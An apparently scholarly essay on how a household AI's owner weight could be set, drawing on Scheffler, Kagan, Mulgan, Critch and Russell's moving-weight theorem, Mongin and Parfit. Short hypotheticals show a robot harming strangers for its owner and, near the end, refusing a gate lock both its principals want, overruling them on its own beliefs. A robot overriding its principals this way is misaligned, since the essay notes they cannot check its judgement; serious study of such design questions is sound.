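Moral philosophers have argued for decades about a number much like *w*, except that theirs multiplies a person's own interests when she decides how to act. Consequentialism holds that one must always do whatever has the best results, counting everybody equally, and a common complaint is that this leaves people no room for their own lives. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, responds with an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to do less than the most good when doing more would require too much sacrifice from the agent.

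He first considers dividing a person's time, so that she must do the most good she can during half of it and may do anything she likes during the rest. He rejects this partly because it would split her into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist", with no unity between her values and her actions. That objection has little force for a household robot, which has no life of its own to unify. His other objection, that no moral limits would apply in the free half, holds fully for the robot. If Harriet owned half of Robbie's time on these terms, Robbie could spend that half delaying planes.

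Scheffler instead lets each person give her own interests *M* times as much weight as anyone else's. She may do what she prefers unless some alternative is better overall and would spare other people a loss more than *M* times as great as what she would lose by choosing it. She has to compare her preferred act with every alternative that is better overall, not only with the best one. Mulgan shows why this matters, and Robbie's three original plans for the trip to Somalia illustrate it. Leaving at once gave Harriet 0 and the strangers 20, heating a meal first gave 2 and 17, and staying to cook gave 3 and 0. Suppose Harriet makes the choice herself and *M* is 7. Compared only with leaving at once, staying is permissible, because the strangers lose 20 and she gains 3, which counts as 21. But if Robbie stays to cook instead of heating a meal, the strangers lose 17 and she gains only 1, which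 counts as 7, so she may not keep him at home all evening.

A robot with an owner weight of 7 would also heat the meal and leave. Scheffler always permits the plan that maximises the weighted sum at *w* = *M*, since no other plan can benefit strangers by more than *M* times what the agent would lose. He also permits the impartial plan, so a person with this prerogative may either favour herself or make the sacrifice. A robot that maximises a weighted sum has to favour its owner whenever doing so gives the higher sum.

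The reason for the multiplier is also different. Scheffler bases it on the fact that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to their importance from an impartial standpoint. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, replies that this describes how people behave without explaining why that behaviour is morally acceptable. Robbie has no projects, so Scheffler's reason could support an owner weight only through Harriet's projects. One would still have to explain why a person's permission to favour herself extends to a machine she sends to act for her.

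### The rich uncle

Kagan's best-known objection, published in 1984, is that the multiplier takes account of how much other people lose but ignores whether the agent causes the loss. Most people think they may keep $10,000 instead of spending it to save a stranger's life. If a life is worth 500 times as much as $10,000 on the common scale, *M* must be at least 500 to permit this. Now suppose someone can inherit $10,000 by killing his rich uncle. The gain and the loss are the same as before, so a multiplier of 500 permits the murder too. Any lower multiplier forbids the murder, but also requires him to give up his $10,000 to save the stranger.

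In the terms of the test for Robbie, the ratio is 500 in both cases. Keeping the money puts *R* at 500 or more, and the wrongness of the murder puts *H* at 500 or less. To rule out every multiplier, Kagan needs only the further judgment that killing the uncle would still be wrong if the inheritance were slightly larger, which hardly anyone would deny.

Scheffler replied in a 1992 essay, which he later revised for a new edition of his book. He points out that Kagan's two cases differ in more than one way, since one victim is a relative and the other a stranger. A fairer comparison would involve a relative in both cases, and it is less obvious that somebody may refuse to pay $10,000 to prevent his uncle's murder. Scheffler doesn't rely much on this objection, because he expects Kagan could find a better-matched pair of cases.

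His main reply is that the two sums are not worth the same to the agent. Losing money one already has usually hurts more than failing to gain it. The inheritance also comes with fear, shame, self-loathing and the risk of prison. If the money is worth 1 unit and these burdens subtract 3, the killer ends up 2 units worse off. No multiplier can then permit the murder, because it enlarges his losses as much as his gains.

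This works for most people, but the rule is still strangely permissive towards anyone without a conscience. Scheffler responds that a lack of qualms does not prove that killing is in someone's interest. Mulgan finds this puzzling, because if killing is bad for the killer regardless of how he feels or what happens to him, it is hard to see why it should not simply count as wrong. On Scheffler's reply, the reason to spare the uncle is that murdering him would be bad for the murderer, which is also odd.

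The reply is even weaker for a robot. Robbie feels no shame and prison would not trouble it, so the burdens would have to fall on Harriet. Unless Robbie is likely to get caught, strangers are then safe only from robots with considerate owners, as in Russell's account of loyal machines.

Scheffler also argues that the harm to other people is greater than Kagan's example suggests. A society in which people routinely killed for profit would be catastrophic, while one in which they keep most of their money is merely bad. He recognises, however, that his multiplier applies to one act at a time, and a single secret murder does not produce a murderous society. A robot manufacturer can use this argument more easily, because the weight it writes into a million machines does create a general practice. But the argument is a reason to stop the machines from harming people, and lowering *w* to do this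 would also make them abandon their owners.

### Favouring oneself without harming others

Scheffler's reply ends by changing the multiplier. In what he calls the no-harm version, people may still give their own interests extra weight when deciding whether to help, but they may not harm anyone unless doing so produces the best result available. The nephew may keep his $10,000 but may not kill his uncle. A robot following this rule would leave the plane alone and, with a weight above 1,500, would stay home to cook. The robot passes the test, but only because the weight no longer applies to every decision.

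The no-harm version can forbid an act that does much more good than one it allows, a surprising consequence that Scheffler accepts. Suppose Robbie can stay home and cook, break a neighbour's fence to reach flood victims, which would do much more good than cooking, or go to Somalia, where it would do the most good and harm nobody. The rule allows Robbie to cook or go to Somalia, but forbids breaking the fence because the harm is not part of the best available plan.

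Scheffler proposed a no-harm version in his 1977 dissertation, then dropped it because he could not see how to justify it. He wanted to allow harm when it produces the best result, such as killing one person to prevent several murders, but any reason to think harming is worse than failing to help seemed to count against allowing that harm too. By 1992 he no longer found this objection decisive. He suggests that rules against harming people are easier to teach, learn and obey than rules that require helping them, and that this might justify forbidding harm for personal gain without forbidding it when it does the most good.

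Mulgan is unconvinced. He asks why ease of teaching, if it is a strong enough reason to forbid harming people for gain, should not also support some limit on harming them for the general good. He doesn't claim to have shown that no justification exists. This dispute may matter less to a designer than to Scheffler, because a designer who wants Robbie never to kill, whatever the benefits, will gladly accept limits of both kinds.

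### Mulgan's argument against a constant multiplier

Anyone who treats harming and not helping alike can dismiss the uncle example, but Mulgan has another objection that applies even to them. He imagines Affluent, a well-off woman deciding how much to give to a famine charity. Suppose a constant multiplier requires her to give 10% of her income. She then hears a rumour that the charity's work has changed, so that each dollar now does either ten times as much good or a tenth as much.

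If the charity has become ten times as effective, she must keep giving until the next dollar matters ten times as much to her as it did at the point where she used to stop. If it has become a tenth as effective, she may stop when the next dollar matters only a tenth as much. Suppose she earns $50,000 and her utility is the logarithm of what she has left.

| Good done by each dollar | What she must give | What she has left |
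|---|---|---|
| A tenth of normal | Nothing | $50,000 |
| Normal | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Ten times normal | $45,500 | $4,500 |

Until she knows whether the rumour is true, she cannot tell whether she morally owes nothing or almost everything. Mulgan accepts that she should give more when her money does more good, but he thinks it unreasonable for her obligations to depend so heavily on the charity's efficiency when, in all three cases, the money would do far more good there than if she kept it.

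A fixed owner weight makes the help Harriet receives depend on outside events in the same way. In the earlier example, with a weight of 5, she gets nine hours of Robbie's time when an hour elsewhere is worth 2. If Robbie becomes ten times as useful to other people, she gets none. If it becomes a tenth as useful to them, she gets 99 hours, the last of which adds only about 0.04 to her utility but would be worth 0.2 to somebody else. The help she receives therefore depends at least as much on how well the aid agencies are doing as on the weight, which was supposed to settle how much Robbie favours her.

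A strict consequentialist would reject the judgment this argument rests on. They would say that if Robbie can save ten times as many people, it should spend more time saving them, and that Harriet was never entitled to her nine hours. Mulgan offers little that would change their mind. His argument is stronger against someone who adopted an owner weight to protect Harriet's ordinary needs, because those needs are the same in all three cases.

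Mulgan rejects the defence that a constant multiplier need only give sensible results in the world as it is. He argues that a moral theory should give the right answers for the right reasons, so it should also work in other plausible circumstances, such as a charity becoming more efficient. The defence is even less suitable for a robot, which over a few years might face a quiet month, a famine and an upgrade that greatly increases what it can do, all with the same *w*.

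One could instead limit what morality can demand. Mulgan thinks any believable limit would be very high, since an emergency could surely oblige somebody to give up most of her wealth. A limit on sacrifice would also not help in the opposite case, where the charity becomes less effective and Affluent owes almost nothing.

The multiplier could also vary with what is at stake. If it rose in proportion to the good a donation would do, Affluent would owe the same amount whether she could save the world or only cure a stranger's mild headache. Mulgan therefore prefers a multiplier that changes more gradually, an idea he takes up again in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997). He concedes in his thesis that this change gives no new answer to Kagan, so the theory would still need a separate rule to stop the nephew from killing his uncle.

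## Adjusting the weights when people disagree about the facts

So far, Harriet, Robbie and the strangers have agreed on how likely each outcome is, but in practice they often won't. Harriet may believe that the aid agencies in Somalia can manage without Robbie, while the people there believe they can't. Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, and Critch and Russell show that when people's probabilities differ, an AI with fixed weights can miss plans that everyone would prefer. To find those plans, the AI has to change the weights as it observes the world, shifting weight toward the people who predicted its observations better.

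### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell imagine that Alice and Bob share a robot that is about to divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes.

If the robot cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan to an even split.

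A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the plan. Suppose it multiplies Alice's utility by *w* and Bob's by 1. When it sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*w*, halving it scores 20*w* + 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30. Alice gets the whole cake if *w* is above 2, Bob gets it if *w* is below ½, and in between they get half each, whatever the colour. At exactly 2, halving the cake scores the same as giving it all to Alice, so the robot could let the colour break the tie. But it would still never give Bob the whole cake, so he would expect at most 20. Likewise, Alice would expect at most 20 when *w* is exactly ½. At every fixed weight, at least one of them expects less than 27.

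The problem arises when the robot applies equal weights again after seeing the cake's colour, because it will then cut the cake in half. If it chose its whole plan beforehand, with equal weights, and judged each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, the bet would score 27 + 27 = 54 and the even split 40. The Polytope Lemma therefore still holds for complete plans.

### How the weights move

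Critch and Russell's theorem describes how an AI has to choose at each moment in order to carry out a Pareto-optimal plan. If Harriet starts with a weight of *w* and Omar with a weight of 1, the AI picks the action that maximises

$$w \cdot P_H(o) \cdot E_H[U_H \mid o] \;+\; P_O(o) \cdot E_O[U_O \mid o].$$

Here *o* is everything the AI has observed so far, and *P<sub>H</sub>*(*o*) is the probability of those observations under Harriet's prior, the probabilities she held before the AI began to observe the world. This probability is conditional on the AI's actions, because they affect what it sees. *E<sub>H</sub>*[*U<sub>H</sub>* | *o*] is the utility Harriet would expect from the action after updating her own beliefs on those observations. The terms for Omar work the same way.

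The AI judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the AI observes. After the AI observes *o*, Harriet's weight relative to Omar's becomes *w* × *P<sub>H</sub>*(*o*)/*P<sub>O</sub>*(*o*). If they always agree about the probabilities, her relative weight stays at *w* and the formula is Harsanyi's.

The proof treats the weights as probabilities. Suppose Harriet has a weight of 3, which is three-quarters of the total. Imagine a game that begins with a hidden toss of a coin that lands heads three times out of four. On heads, the world works exactly as Harriet believes and the player scores Harriet's utility. On tails, the world works as Omar believes and the player scores Omar's. The player's expected score is then

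$$\tfrac{3}{4}\,E_H[U_H] + \tfrac{1}{4}\,E_O[U_O].$$

A Pareto-optimal plan maximises this weighted sum, so an AI with such a plan acts just as a good player of the game would.

A good player never sees the coin but can learn about it from observations. If Harriet thought a dry morning unlikely and the morning is dry, the coin probably landed tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after observations *o* is proportional to ¾ × *P<sub>H</sub>*(*o*), and the probability of tails to ¼ × *P<sub>O</sub>*(*o*). The player uses these probabilities to pick the action with the highest expected score, which is the action the theorem requires. The same argument works for any number of people.

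In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. She then counts nine times as much as he does, which is above the threshold of 2, so she gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, Bob counts nine times as much as Alice and gets the whole cake.

The rule can also lead a robot that favours its owner to share more. Suppose Alice owns the robot and has a weight of 5. With fixed weights, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. With moving weights, a red cake raises her weight to 45 and a green one lowers it to 5/9, so the robot cuts a green cake in half. Given their own beliefs, Alice expects 29 instead of 30 and Bob expects 18 instead of nothing.

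The hidden coin is a device for the proof, and nobody has to believe in it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, calls it a fiction that ties facts to values, in which either Harriet is right about the world and her utility is the correct goal, or Omar is right and his is. Being right about the colour of a cake doesn't make Alice more deserving of it, and the only reason to give it to her is that she and Bob both wanted the bet.

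### An owner who predicts badly

To see how quickly an owner can lose her advantage, suppose Harriet starts with three times Omar's weight, and the only thing they disagree about is the weather. She gives each morning a 40% chance of being dry and he gives it 60%. The next ten mornings are all dry. Each one multiplies her relative weight by 0.4/0.6, so after ten it is

$$3 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.052.$$

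| Dry mornings | Harriet's weight when Omar's is 1 | Her share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.052 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.0009 | 0.1% |

Harriet loses her lead after three mornings, and after ten Robbie counts Omar's interests about 19 times as heavily as hers. Testing a fixed weight showed that Robbie may abandon Harriet because other people's needs are great, but here it does so because she forecasts the weather badly, even though nobody's needs have changed.

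She might still have agreed to this beforehand. She put the chance of ten dry mornings at about 1 in 10,000, so she seemed to give up very little by promising Omar most of Robbie's attention if that happened. She also expected the weather to match her predictions, which would increase her weight.

The long-run speed of the change depends on how accurate each person is. Let *p*(*s*) be the true frequency of an observation *s*, such as a dry morning, and *q<sub>H</sub>*(*s*) the probability that Harriet gives it. Her inaccuracy is

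$$D_H = \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q_H(s)},$$

which statisticians call the relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if her probabilities match the true frequencies, and positive otherwise. If *D<sub>O</sub>* measures Omar's inaccuracy in the same way, the logarithm of Harriet's relative weight changes by *D<sub>O</sub>* − *D<sub>H</sub>* per observation on average.

Suppose 60% of mornings really are dry, so Omar is exactly right and *D<sub>O</sub>* is zero. Harriet's inaccuracy is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081. In the long run, her weight falls by about 8% a morning and halves roughly every nine mornings. After a year of typical weather, it is less than a trillionth of Omar's. Multiplying her starting weight by ten delays this decline by only about 28 mornings.

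If half of all mornings are dry, Harriet and Omar are equally inaccurate and her weight has no drift in either direction. But it still rises or falls by a factor of 1.5 every morning, and these changes accumulate. After 100 mornings, there is more than a one-in-three chance that her weight has moved by a factor of at least 50. One of them then gets nearly all of Robbie's help by luck.

Under this rule, people lose more weight for failing to learn than for starting out ignorant, because a prior also covers how a person would learn. Suppose Harriet starts at 40% because she predicts as if she had already seen two dry mornings and three wet ones, and she adds each new morning to the count. Her forecast rises to 50% after one dry morning and 57% after two. She gives a run of ten dry mornings a probability of about 1.1%, while Omar, who stays at 60%, gives it 0.6%. After such a run, her weight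 therefore rises from 3 to about 5.5.

If Robbie observes something that a person was certain couldn't happen, that person's weight drops to zero, and no later prediction can restore it. If this happens to Harriet, Robbie has no reason to act on her preferences, just as Robbie had no reason to walk around Omar's flower bed when his weight was zero.

### The frozen lake experiment

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small program that follows the rule. The program moves north, south, east or west across a simulated grid called FrozenLake, which contains two goals. We can call the program's two principals Alice and Bob. Alice wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Bob wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of sending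 the program to the wrong square.

In one run, the ice was not slippery. The program set off towards Bob's goal, but each successful move multiplied Alice's weight relative to his by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight such moves, her relative weight had grown about sixfold, and the program turned towards her goal. In the other, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. Alice had thought this impossible, so her weight fell to zero and the program went to Bob's goal.

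Desai and colleagues also asked how these runs would look to the loser, who might want to end the arrangement. From each point on the program's path, they simulated 100 continuations in a world that matched the loser's beliefs. When the ice was firm, Bob's expected reward stayed high until the program turned away from his goal, and then fell sharply. When the ice was slippery, Alice could tell after the first move that the program would never reach her goal.

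The same temptation would be stronger for Harriet, who owns Robbie and can presumably switch it off. If she would switch it off once her share fell to 5%, Omar has little reason to accept a bet whose prize is Robbie's future service. Critch and Russell recognise that their approach works only if people uphold the agreement after their bets are settled.

The experiment confirms that a program can follow the rule, but the test is very small. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that the grid has very few states and that the program can see its whole situation, although the theory is about agents that can't. The researchers also supplied the beliefs and preferences themselves instead of getting them from real people. Later tests are hard to find. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch said individual researchers had shown interest but there had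 been no flurry of follow-up work.

### Markets that favour accurate traders

Economists had already studied the same shift in weights in markets. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley describe traders who bet on which of two events will happen in each period. If the traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, the ratio between two traders' wealth changes by exactly the factor in Critch and Russell's theorem. For example, if Harriet began with three times Omar's wealth and they bet against each other every morning, ten dry mornings would leave her with about 5% of their combined wealth.

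Market prices in this model are an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. As money moves to the better forecasters, prices move towards their forecasts, just as a statistician shifts belief towards the models that fit the data. If one trader has exactly the right beliefs, that trader eventually owns nearly all the wealth.

How far this holds depends on how traders save and invest. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, describes earlier work on traders who all follow the same savings rule. In that work, traders who predicted badly could survive if nobody maximised the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome. Sandroni proves that if traders choose their own savings and are equally patient, the market drives out those who make inaccurate predictions. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show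 that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, traders' long-run survival depends only on their beliefs and patience, not on their attitudes to risk.

Patience can make up for bad predictions. In the weather example, Harriet could survive alongside Omar if he valued each day at 90% of the day before and she valued each day at about 97.6%. The result also depends on *complete* markets, in which people can bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley find that the market may no longer favour accurate traders when some bets are unavailable. An AI that follows Critch and Russell's rule doesn't have these missing bets, since it settles every bet that its observations can decide.

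This comparison may reassure some people, since many societies let investors profit from knowing more. Filan suggested this to Critch and added that someone who knows little about individual companies can buy a fund that holds the whole market. Harriet could do something similar by adopting Omar's forecasts, which would keep her weight at 3 whatever the weather. But she would have to know that the bet was happening and that she would probably lose it. Critch replied that the stock market gives a lot of resources to those who predict it best and leaves out people without powerful institutions behind them. He hopes that whoever controls powerful AI systems will share information so that nobody starts at a disadvantage.

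### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The case for moving the weights is that everyone wants it beforehand. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such unanimity is not always a good reason. Agreement carries authority when people want the same thing for the same reasons, but he calls it spurious when their reasons contradict each other. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

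The cake bet fits this description. Alice wants it because she expects a red cake and Bob because he expects a green one, and they can't both be right. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total of 30 and the even split produces 40, so anyone who weights Alice and Bob equally can see that the bet wastes 10 units.

A designer could respond by changing what counts as an improvement. In *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) observe that tastes can't be wrong but beliefs can. If Alice likes icing and Bob likes sponge, a trade between them makes both better off. If they trade only because they disagree about the facts, at least one of them may be making a mistake. Gilboa and colleagues therefore count one option as better for everyone only if each person prefers it given their own beliefs and there is a single set of beliefs under which everyone would prefer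 it.

The cake bet meets only the first requirement. If *p* is the probability of a red cake, Alice prefers the bet when 30*p* exceeds 20, which requires *p* to be above ⅔. Bob prefers it when 30(1 − *p*) exceeds 20, which requires *p* to be below ⅓, so no single probability would lead both of them to prefer the bet.

People can disagree about the facts and still agree on a plan. Suppose Robbie can fit a lock to the gate that Harriet and Omar share. The lock costs each of them 1 unit and saves each 10 if a burglar comes. Harriet thinks the chance of a burglar is 15% and Omar thinks it is 40%. Both want the lock, and both would still want it if they both thought the chance was 15%, so the plan meets both requirements.

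In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the option under each person's beliefs. Suppose the loser of the cake bet gets a pudding worth 15 instead of nothing. Alice now prefers the bet if *p* is above ⅓ and Bob prefers it if *p* is below ⅔. The bet passes the earlier test because both would want it if they agreed that the colours were equally likely. But by Alice's beliefs, Bob can expect 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 30 = 16.5, which is less than the 20 he would get from an even split. She thinks he is making a mistake, and he thinks the same about her, so the bet fails the stricter test.

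A designer who accepts either test need not let the weights move in the original cake example, because neither test counts the bet as an improvement on an even split. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting condition may be too narrow for people who don't reason with precise probabilities. Concern about this kind of trade has also reached finance. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare markets when traders hold different beliefs, and makes a case for restricting trade. Blume and Easley, two of its authors, had already shown how complete markets favour accurate traders.

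Critch defends the rule on different grounds. He values Pareto-optimality because it makes people more likely to cooperate. Two countries might build one AI together if each expects 27 from it, but build rival systems if each expects only 20. If the rivalry could lead to war, an agreement based on incompatible beliefs may be better than none. Critch told Filan that he doesn't regard the theorem as a statement of how an AI should behave, and that he expects many bad results from it.

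This argument is reasonable when the parties would otherwise fight. It applies less well to Robbie, because Harriet can buy a robot without Omar's agreement and he has no rival project to give up. A NIPS reviewer also doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality, since in practice they often prefer a fair plan to one that is better in theory but unfair to them.

### Getting people to reveal their beliefs

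The theorem assumes that everyone's priors are common knowledge, meaning Alice knows Bob's priors, Bob knows that she knows them, and so on. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. If Alice knew that Bob had already seen the cake, she would abandon her own forecast and adopt his. The theorem is therefore meant for disagreements that remain after people have heard each other out.

It is unclear how common such disagreements are. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior cannot disagree if their current beliefs are common knowledge. Critch thinks that real people start from different priors, so they can go on disagreeing. But he told Filan that people rarely have common knowledge of what they disagree about. When he has pursued a persistent disagreement for long enough, he has always found some confusion, miscommunication or difference in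 information behind it. This is a good reply to anyone who uses Aumann's theorem to call disagreement irrational, but it also weakens the case for using Critch's own theorem. If Harriet's low forecast comes from a misunderstanding, Robbie should correct the misunderstanding instead of lowering her weight.

People also change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new, and the theorem does not account for this. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch adds that one person might trade information for a larger weight, but leaves open how an AI could arrange a fair exchange.

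Even people who know their own beliefs may not report them honestly, and the cake example shows that the rule doesn't prevent this. One of the reviewers thought it would, since it rewards whoever describes the world most accurately. Suppose the weights start equal and Bob honestly reports a 90% chance of green. If Alice falsely says that red and green are equally likely, a red cake makes her weight five times Bob's, so she still gets all of it. A green cake makes her weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 of his, which is just enough for her to get half. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly, while Bob expects only 18.

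Bob can do the same. The table shows what Alice and Bob expect, in that order, each judging by their real beliefs.

| | Bob reports 90% green | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red | 27 and 27 | 18 and 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29 and 18 | 20 and 20 |

Alice expects 2 more if she reports 50%, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for him. If both report 50%, the robot sees no disagreement and cuts the cake in half, so they get the even split that the bet was supposed to improve on. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because Alice values her weight only for the cake it gets her. Her true forecast gives her far more weight than she needs when the cake is red and too little when it is green, and the false report moves some of that weight to the green case.

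### People who never took the bet

Alice and Bob had a chance to discuss the bet, but the people in Somalia never spoke to Harriet, and most people Robbie affects will not know that it exists. Nobody asked them for forecasts, and they did not agree to have their preferences count for less if their forecasts were wrong. A designer who applied the rule to them would have to guess their priors, then reduce their weights if predictions based on those guesses turned out to be wrong.

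Robbie's observations also come mostly from Harriet's surroundings, which she knows better than any stranger does. Suppose she has an owner weight of 5 and gives a probability of 0.6 to each thing that Robbie sees in her house, such as which rooms she uses and when the post arrives. A stranger who has never been there gives each a probability of 0.5. After 50 observations, Harriet's weight relative to the stranger's has grown by a factor of 1.2<sup>50</sup>, or about 9,100, from 5 to more than 45,000. Robbie would delay the plane to save her meeting at any weight above 600, so it will delay the plane if the passengers are as unfamiliar with her house as the stranger is.

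The same rule can therefore make Robbie abandon an owner who predicts badly and become servile to one who predicts well. A sensible stranger would object that they had no opinion about Harriet's kitchen and would have accepted hers if asked. Accepting it would have kept the ratio at 5, but nobody asked the stranger. Babies and people with severe dementia could not have answered, and they have the most to lose from a rule that gives more weight to people who forecast well.

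When Filan asked how the research might do harm, Critch imagined somebody simply running the formula. Everyone would be pleased at first, because the plan would look good according to their own beliefs, but those whose beliefs were wrong would later suffer badly.

### Keeping the weights fixed

A designer can avoid these problems by giving Robbie its own beliefs and keeping the weights fixed. Robbie can still learn from people's forecasts. Suppose it starts by thinking that Harriet and Omar are equally likely to be right about the weather. After ten dry mornings, it is about 98% confident in Omar's forecasts and puts the chance of another dry morning at about 60%. It uses this figure when evaluating outcomes for both of them, but still gives Harriet's preferences three times the weight of Omar's.

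The difference matters when Robbie has time for only one job the next day. Hanging out Harriet's washing is worth 2 units to her if the morning is dry and nothing if it is wet. Mending Omar's bicycle is worth 1 unit to him in any weather. Under Critch and Russell's rule, Robbie uses Harriet's reduced weight and her 0.4 probability of a dry morning, so the washing scores 0.052 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 0.04 and Robbie mends the bicycle. With fixed weights and Robbie's own probability of 0.6, the washing scores about 3 × 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, and Robbie hangs it out.

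Robbie can also average the two forecasts instead of choosing between them. If half of all mornings are dry, Harriet's 40% and Omar's 60% are both wrong, but their average is right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about standard models of markets. In these models, the market selects the most accurate trader and so loses the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases.

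Using its own beliefs also stops Robbie from acting on a mistake it can see. Suppose Harriet has an infection and is certain that a herbal tea will cure it, while Robbie has good evidence that she needs antibiotics. An AI that judges her interests by her beliefs would bring the tea unless something it had observed would change her mind. Robbie would prefer the antibiotics, because it shares her goal and disagrees only about how to reach it. This is close to Harsanyi's proposal to follow informed preferences, though Harriet may not welcome it.

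With fixed weights, Robbie may choose a plan even when everyone prefers another. In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expect 20 when they could have expected 27. Anyone who accepts Mongin's objection will not consider this much of a loss.

A more serious loss occurs when people agree with each other and Robbie disagrees with them. Suppose Harriet and Omar both put the chance of a burglar at 30%, but Robbie puts it at 5%. By their estimate, the lock on the gate saves each of them 3 units and costs 1. By Robbie's, it saves each of them only half a unit, so Robbie refuses to fit it. Harriet and Omar want the lock for the same reason, so their agreement is not spurious, and the plan passes even the stricter test that Gayer and colleagues propose. Robbie is right to refuse only if it knows more about burglars than they do. They can't easily check whether it does, and a machine with badly calibrated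 beliefs would overrule them in the same way.

People who want to bet can still do so openly. Critch and Russell suggest that a contract could be more attractive to both sides if it made its bets explicit. Alice and Bob could instruct their robot to settle a particular bet about the cake, with a limit on how much either could lose. This would give them their 27 units each without changing anyone's weight in the robot's other decisions.

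## Checking what happens when every owner's AI is partial

The tests so far have mostly looked at what one robot does with a given weight. But a manufacturer sells many robots that give their owners the same extra weight, so Harriet will live among machines that favour her neighbours over her.

Suppose Harriet and Omar live next door to each other and each owns a robot. Harriet's robot, Robbie, can save her a walk by parking her car across Omar's drive, in which case she gains 1 unit and he loses 3. Omar's robot can do the same to her. The table gives Harriet's result first and Omar's second.

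| | Omar's robot holds back | Omar's robot blocks her drive |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie holds back | 0 and 0 | −3 and 1 |
| Robbie blocks Omar's drive | 1 and −3 | −2 and −2 |

Each robot blocks the other drive whenever its owner weight *w* exceeds 3. At a weight of 4, both robots block and both owners end at −2, while at a weight of 2, neither robot blocks and both owners stay at 0.

Neither owner can fix this alone. If Harriet lowers Robbie's weight to 2 while Omar's robot stays at 4, she falls from −2 to −3. If Omar's robot is at 2, she gains 1 by setting Robbie to 4. Each owner does better with the higher setting whatever the other does, so both end up at −2 when they choose separately. If they had to choose one weight for both robots, they would keep it below 3.

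Harriet and Omar would probably agree on an even lower weight. If each robot can also gain its owner 1 by making the neighbour lose 2, then with a shared weight of 2.5 both robots will do it, and each owner will lose 1 overall. When Harriet and Omar get the same opportunities, a practice that gains each of them 1 and loses each of them *r* benefits them only if *r* is below 1, so the best shared weight is 1. Two selfish owners in equal positions would therefore agree on impartial robots, even without Harsanyi's concern for judging society impersonally.

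With more people, each person's loss can be too small to notice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes commuters who each save time by driving instead of taking the bus, but delay a thousand others by two seconds each. If driving saves Harriet ten minutes, she gains 600 seconds and the others lose 2,000 in total, about 3.3 times as much, so a robot that gives her a weight of 5 will drive her to work. If the robots of all 1,001 commuters do the same, each commuter saves ten minutes and loses 33 minutes. Robots that ignored two-second delays would cause the same traffic jam even at a weight of 1.

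### Parfit's argument that partiality can defeat itself

Parfit uses such cases against common-sense morality, the view that we owe more to our children, friends, patients and clients than to strangers. In one of his examples, two parents who cannot communicate can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one. Each parent's child suffers less if that parent saves their own child, whatever the other parent does. But if both parents do this, both children suffer the greater harm.

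Another of his examples is closer to Robbie's situation. Two prisoners face a prisoner's dilemma, but their lawyers make the choices. If both lawyers give priority to their own clients, both clients do worse than they would if neither lawyer did. Parfit points out that the problem is the same whether people give priority to themselves or to somebody else.

He calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. He doesn't think this refutes the view that it is rational to pursue one's own interests, because that view isn't meant to work for a group. He argues that a moral theory is different because it has to cover how we should all act.

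Parfit proposes a limited revision for these cases. Ideally, everyone should stop giving priority to their own people. If some will not, a person should still stop as long as enough others do too. There are enough if the people represented by those who stop end up better off than if everyone had given priority.

Suppose 100 owners each have a robot that can gain its owner 1 unit by imposing a total loss of 3 units, spread evenly over the other 99 owners.

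| Robots that hold back | Result for each of their owners | Result for each other owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | −2 |
| 34 | −2 | −0.97 |
| 35 | −1.97 | −0.94 |
| 67 | −1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0 | |

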